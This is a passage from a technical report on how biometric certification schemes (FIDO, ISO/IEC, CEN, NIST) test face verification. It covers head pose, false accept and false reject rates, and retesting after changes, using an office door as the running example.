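The last column applies to each type of fake, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a paper mask. One passage in the rules assigns the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+ instead, but the sample-size calculations support the table.

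Both error rates are calculated per transaction, which can include several attempts and should last no more than 30 seconds. If the camera gets no usable picture in any of the attempts, the laboratory counts the transaction as a false rejection, so a product cannot lower its FRR by refusing turned faces.

To measure the FRR, the laboratory has each person make ten transactions under varied conditions. For faces, the Alliance's examples of these conditions are lighting, pose and expression. The laboratory records the conditions it chooses in a test plan, which the Alliance must approve. But the rules don't specify head angles or require a separate result for turned heads.

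A product can therefore pass despite a high error rate at one angle. Suppose 245 people each turn their heads 45 degrees in one of their ten transactions and look straight at the camera in the other nine. A product that rejected 40% of the transactions with turned heads and almost none of the others would have an FRR of about 4% and would probably pass if the limit were 5%.

The test is also easier than verification at a door because the people chosen for it have practised with the product and want to succeed. The Alliance sets targets for their age, gender and skin tone but not for their height, which affects pitch in front of a fixed camera. Laboratories don't have to test every environment that might raise the FRR, because the Alliance treats a higher FRR as an inconvenience to the user.

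### How FIDO laboratories test false accepts

Laboratories measure the FAR by storing the pictures from each person's genuine transactions and comparing them with everyone else's references. These pictures show people trying to be recognised as themselves, and nobody looks for the head angle at which they most resemble another person. The attacks with fakes don't test this either, because each fake copies the enrolled person's face.

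For both error rates, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval must be below the limit. A product whose true error rate is slightly over the limit therefore has about a one-in-five chance of passing, compared with one in twenty at the more usual 95%. If a test produces no errors, the upper end of the interval is 1.61/n, instead of 3/n at 95%.

245 people form 29,890 pairs, so the Alliance calculates that if a test produces no errors, the FAR is below 0.0054%. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but many of them share a person, so the correct upper limit is higher. It could be as high as about 1.3%, which is the limit when only 122 pairs with no person in common are counted.

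If there are errors, the laboratory uses a bootstrap to calculate the confidence interval. In the Alliance's simulation, a product could pass the 0.01% limit with 23 false accepts among 298,900 comparisons. But the simulation distributed those errors at random, while real false accepts may come from a few people who resemble many others.

Buyers should also check whether the laboratory or the supplier measured a quoted FAR. At BioLevels 1 and 2, the laboratory tests only whether the FAR is below 1%. The supplier must also declare an FAR of at most one in 10,000, based on its own test of at least 245 people. The laboratory reviews the supplier's report and checks that its own results are consistent with the declared figure, but its test of 25 people is too small to confirm that figure.

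### FIDO certificates for remote identity checks

The Alliance's other programme covers software that compares a selfie with the photograph in an identity document. The document photograph can come from a picture of the document or from its chip.

| Level | Reference | People | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picture of the document or photograph from the chip | 25 | 1% | 7% |
| 2 | Picture of the document | 100 | One in 3,000 | 7% |
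| 2 | Photograph from the chip | 100 | One in 3,000 | 5% |

No type of fake may succeed in more than 7% of attacks, and the success rate for all types together must be below 4%. The ten genuine transactions follow the same procedure as for devices, so the results also don't include an error rate by pose.

Under version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's rules for certifying face verification, a supplier only has to document its protection against injection attacks, in which someone feeds a picture or video into the system without using the camera. The laboratory checks the documents. The Alliance's *Face Verification*, a web page promoting the programme, includes these attacks among the threats the programme tests, so a short description of a certificate can suggest more testing than the rules require.

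Both programmes offer an optional test in which the laboratory uses at least 245 people and calculates the FRR separately for three age groups, two genders and three ranges of skin tone. Each FRR has to be below 6%, a limit the Alliance chose after simulating how often a small group would appear to differ by chance. A similar test for pose could set a separate limit for people who turn their heads 20 degrees.

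Neither programme is designed for a fixed camera at an office door, but a supplier may still advertise a certificate that its software earned on a phone. People usually hold a phone in front of their face, while a door camera may be mounted well above face height, so the certificate provides little evidence of how the software handles pitch at the door.

### Changes after certification

A new camera or recognition network can invalidate an earlier test. For device components, the FIDO Alliance (2024) requires a new certification after any hardware change that affects biometric performance. If only the software changes, but in a way that affects matching, an accredited laboratory has to retest the product. The laboratory can reuse the pictures from the earlier test if the supplier has not received them. For minor software changes that do not affect matching, the supplier's written justification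 is enough.

Reusing the pictures gives a fair comparison between two networks, but it shows little about the effect of changing how frames are selected. Suppose an update makes a device accept faces turned up to 30 degrees instead of 20. The unchanged recognition network now receives pictures that the old version would have rejected, and the earlier test may not have stored any of them.

Certificates for remote identity checks expire after three years. In both programmes, the certificate lists the product version, the level and the test environment, but it doesn't have to include error rates by pose. The laboratory can give its full report only to the Alliance and the supplier. A buyer who wants to know which head poses the laboratory tested has to ask the supplier for the report and the test plan.

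### A standard for access control

*Information technology* (ISO/IEC 19795-5, 2011) is more relevant to Maria's door because it describes a test of biometric access control. ISO and IEC publish the method, and the testing organisation reports the result. The public contents list includes a controlled indoor environment, the selection and training of the test group, the time between enrolment and verification, and impostor tests. The standard also sets grades for enrolment, matching and transaction time, and gives methods for calculating confidence limits.

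A grade makes products easier to compare if the testers used similar people and conditions. However, the contents list has no heading for head pose. The grade limits and the required number of people are in the full text, which is not free. A buyer should ask for the error rates behind a grade and the head poses in the test, because a good grade from a controlled indoor test could come almost entirely from frontal faces.

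### The European tests of face orientation

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2026) published the first part of a series on testing biometric products, CEN/TS 18212, in April 2026. Any certification body or industry can adopt the series, according to its part on evaluation methods, *Personal identification*. An *application profile* specifies the tests, settings and pass criteria for a particular use. Two certificates that refer to the series may therefore be based on different tests if they use different profiles.

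CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), the final draft of the part on faces, lists tests with different backgrounds, cameras and reference pictures. Its extended tests also vary lighting, facial expression, appearance and "face orientation towards the TOE" (the target of evaluation, or product under test). Unlike the FIDO rules, CEN treats orientation as a separate test.

The orientation test appears in the profiles for identity checks by video call and for adding credentials to a digital identity wallet. In both, the person is probably looking at a screen. CEN's *Personal identification* (2024), an early working draft, also included the test in a profile for automated border gates, which are more like an office door. A door's owner would need to check whether that profile is in CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), the version published in June 2026.

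The free documents do not give how far people turn their heads, how many people take part or how many rejections a product is allowed. The test could provide good evidence of how well a product handles pose if it sets an error limit for each angle. If it only requires a few successful attempts with a turned head, it would mainly detect products that fail badly.

CEN's scope for the face part also excludes the performance of human operators in identity checks. A certificate therefore provides no evidence of how well a guard checks people the system has rejected.

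### When the camera keeps trying

How a door's system captures pictures affects how well any of these tests can measure its FAR. CEN's *Personal identification* (2025), a guide to biometric checks based on identity documents, describes two capture methods. A *quality-driven* system waits for a picture that is good enough, then compares it with the reference. A *score-driven* system compares one picture after another with the reference until a score reaches the threshold or time runs out.

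A score-driven system may stop after two pictures of a rightful user but compare 30 pictures of an impostor. If a tester compares only the two stored pictures with other people's references, the simulated impostor gets fewer chances than in real use. If the FMR is 0.01% per picture and the results are independent, the chance of a false accept is 0.02% for two pictures and 0.3% for 30. The real difference is probably smaller because successive pictures resemble each other, but an impostor can make them differ by turning his head.

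CEN concludes that the FAR of a score-driven system cannot be measured from stored pictures. Supporting a claimed FAR of 0.5% by direct measurement would take several thousand independent tests, and CEN doubts that so many people could try a border gate with someone else's passport. A quality-driven system is easier to evaluate because neither the reference nor the match threshold affects which picture it selects. For a door with a pose limit, this is a reason to select the picture before comparing it.

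### What NIST's tests provide

NIST tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit and publishes the results, but it does not certify products. A supplier can truthfully advertise a high rank in a NIST test, but the rank does not guarantee that the whole access control system will work at a particular door, because NIST did not test the algorithm with that door's camera, lighting or users.

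NIST's 2024 report on pose estimators covers how accurately programs measure a head turn, but not how often that turn causes a false rejection. Busch's *Face Image Quality and Demographic Variability* (2026) cites another result from NIST's work on image defects. When testers discarded the images with the lowest quality scores, the FNMR of the rest fell, and OFIQ performed best. NIST produced this ranking, though Busch lists OFIQ among his own projects.

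This is good evidence that OFIQ's overall quality score helps identify difficult pictures, but it does not give a particular system's FNMR at a yaw of 20 degrees.

### Limits on pictures and limits on errors

*A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents* (Ridao, 2025) attributes the pose limits for passport photographs (5 degrees of yaw and pitch, 8 of roll) to ISO/IEC 29794-5, the standard for face image quality, and to guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). According to Busch, however, ISO/IEC 29794-5 provides measures for requirements that other standards set.

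Busch lists three kinds of image to which the same measures apply: references for travel documents, references captured live at a border kiosk, and probes at an automated gate. A strict limit makes sense for a passport photograph, because a photographer can retake it and many systems will use it for years. Probes at a gate need their own limits, such as those Kurz and colleagues validated.

A picture can also break a photograph rule without being difficult to match. Passport rules require square shoulders as well as a frontal head, and ISO/IEC 29794-5 has a separate measure for this. Ridao wrote a program to calculate it from two shoulder landmarks. On 121 portraits, the program's scores correlated at 0.80 with one person's judgement of how far the shoulders were turned. This correlation is evidence about compliance with the rule, not about recognition. If Maria twists her shoulders but looks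 straight at the camera, alignment cuts most of her shoulders out of the picture before the network processes it.

A limit on picture quality therefore cannot replace a limit on verification errors, because the error rate also depends on the network, the threshold and the other picture in the comparison. That is why programs in the studio tests differed so much at the same angle. The EU's Entry/Exit System requires frontal pictures and also limits the FNMR at a stated FMR.

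### How the EU AI Act treats verification

The EU's AI Act lists remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement and typically at a distance, as a high-risk use. The listing exempts biometric verification systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The Act's recitals mention security access to premises as an example.

Maria's door should therefore fall outside that entry, so the start dates of the high-risk duties do not affect it on this ground. A camera that tries to identify everyone who walks past could be treated differently, even if it uses the same network. Being exempt does not show that a system is accurate, and the Act sets no range of head angles for verification.

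### Comparing the schemes with a pose-specific claim

To claim that a door's face verification works at certain head angles, the owner needs a stated range of poses, error limits within that range, and a test of what happens just outside it. The table compares the schemes on these points. "Not public" means that the information is not in the free documents.

| Scheme | Range of poses | Error limit by pose | Test outside the range | Retest after changes |
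|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO, devices | Left to the test plan | None | None required | Depends on the change |
| FIDO, remote checks | Left to the test plan | None | None required | Certificate expires after three years |
| ISO/IEC 19795-5 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| CEN/TS 18212-5 | Separate orientation test, angles not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

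A FIDO test with 245 people is large enough to support a useful FRR claim at one angle. If each person made one attempt with their head turned 20 degrees, the FIDO limit of 5% at 80% confidence would allow up to eight rejections. With no rejections, the laboratory could claim an FRR below about 1.2% at 95% confidence. The laboratory would only have to fix the angle beforehand, measure it independently and report those attempts separately. A test with 25 people is too small because, even with no rejections, the laboratory could only claim an FRR below about 11%.

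An owner could commission such a test as well as a standard certificate. It should use the door's own camera at its final height and include heads turned slightly beyond the claimed limit, to check how often the system accepts them. It would also need a separate impostor test, in which people present their own faces at the same angles against other people's references. If the camera, network or pose estimator changes, the laboratory should first repeat the attempts near the limit, because small changes in scores or estimated angles have the greatest effect there.
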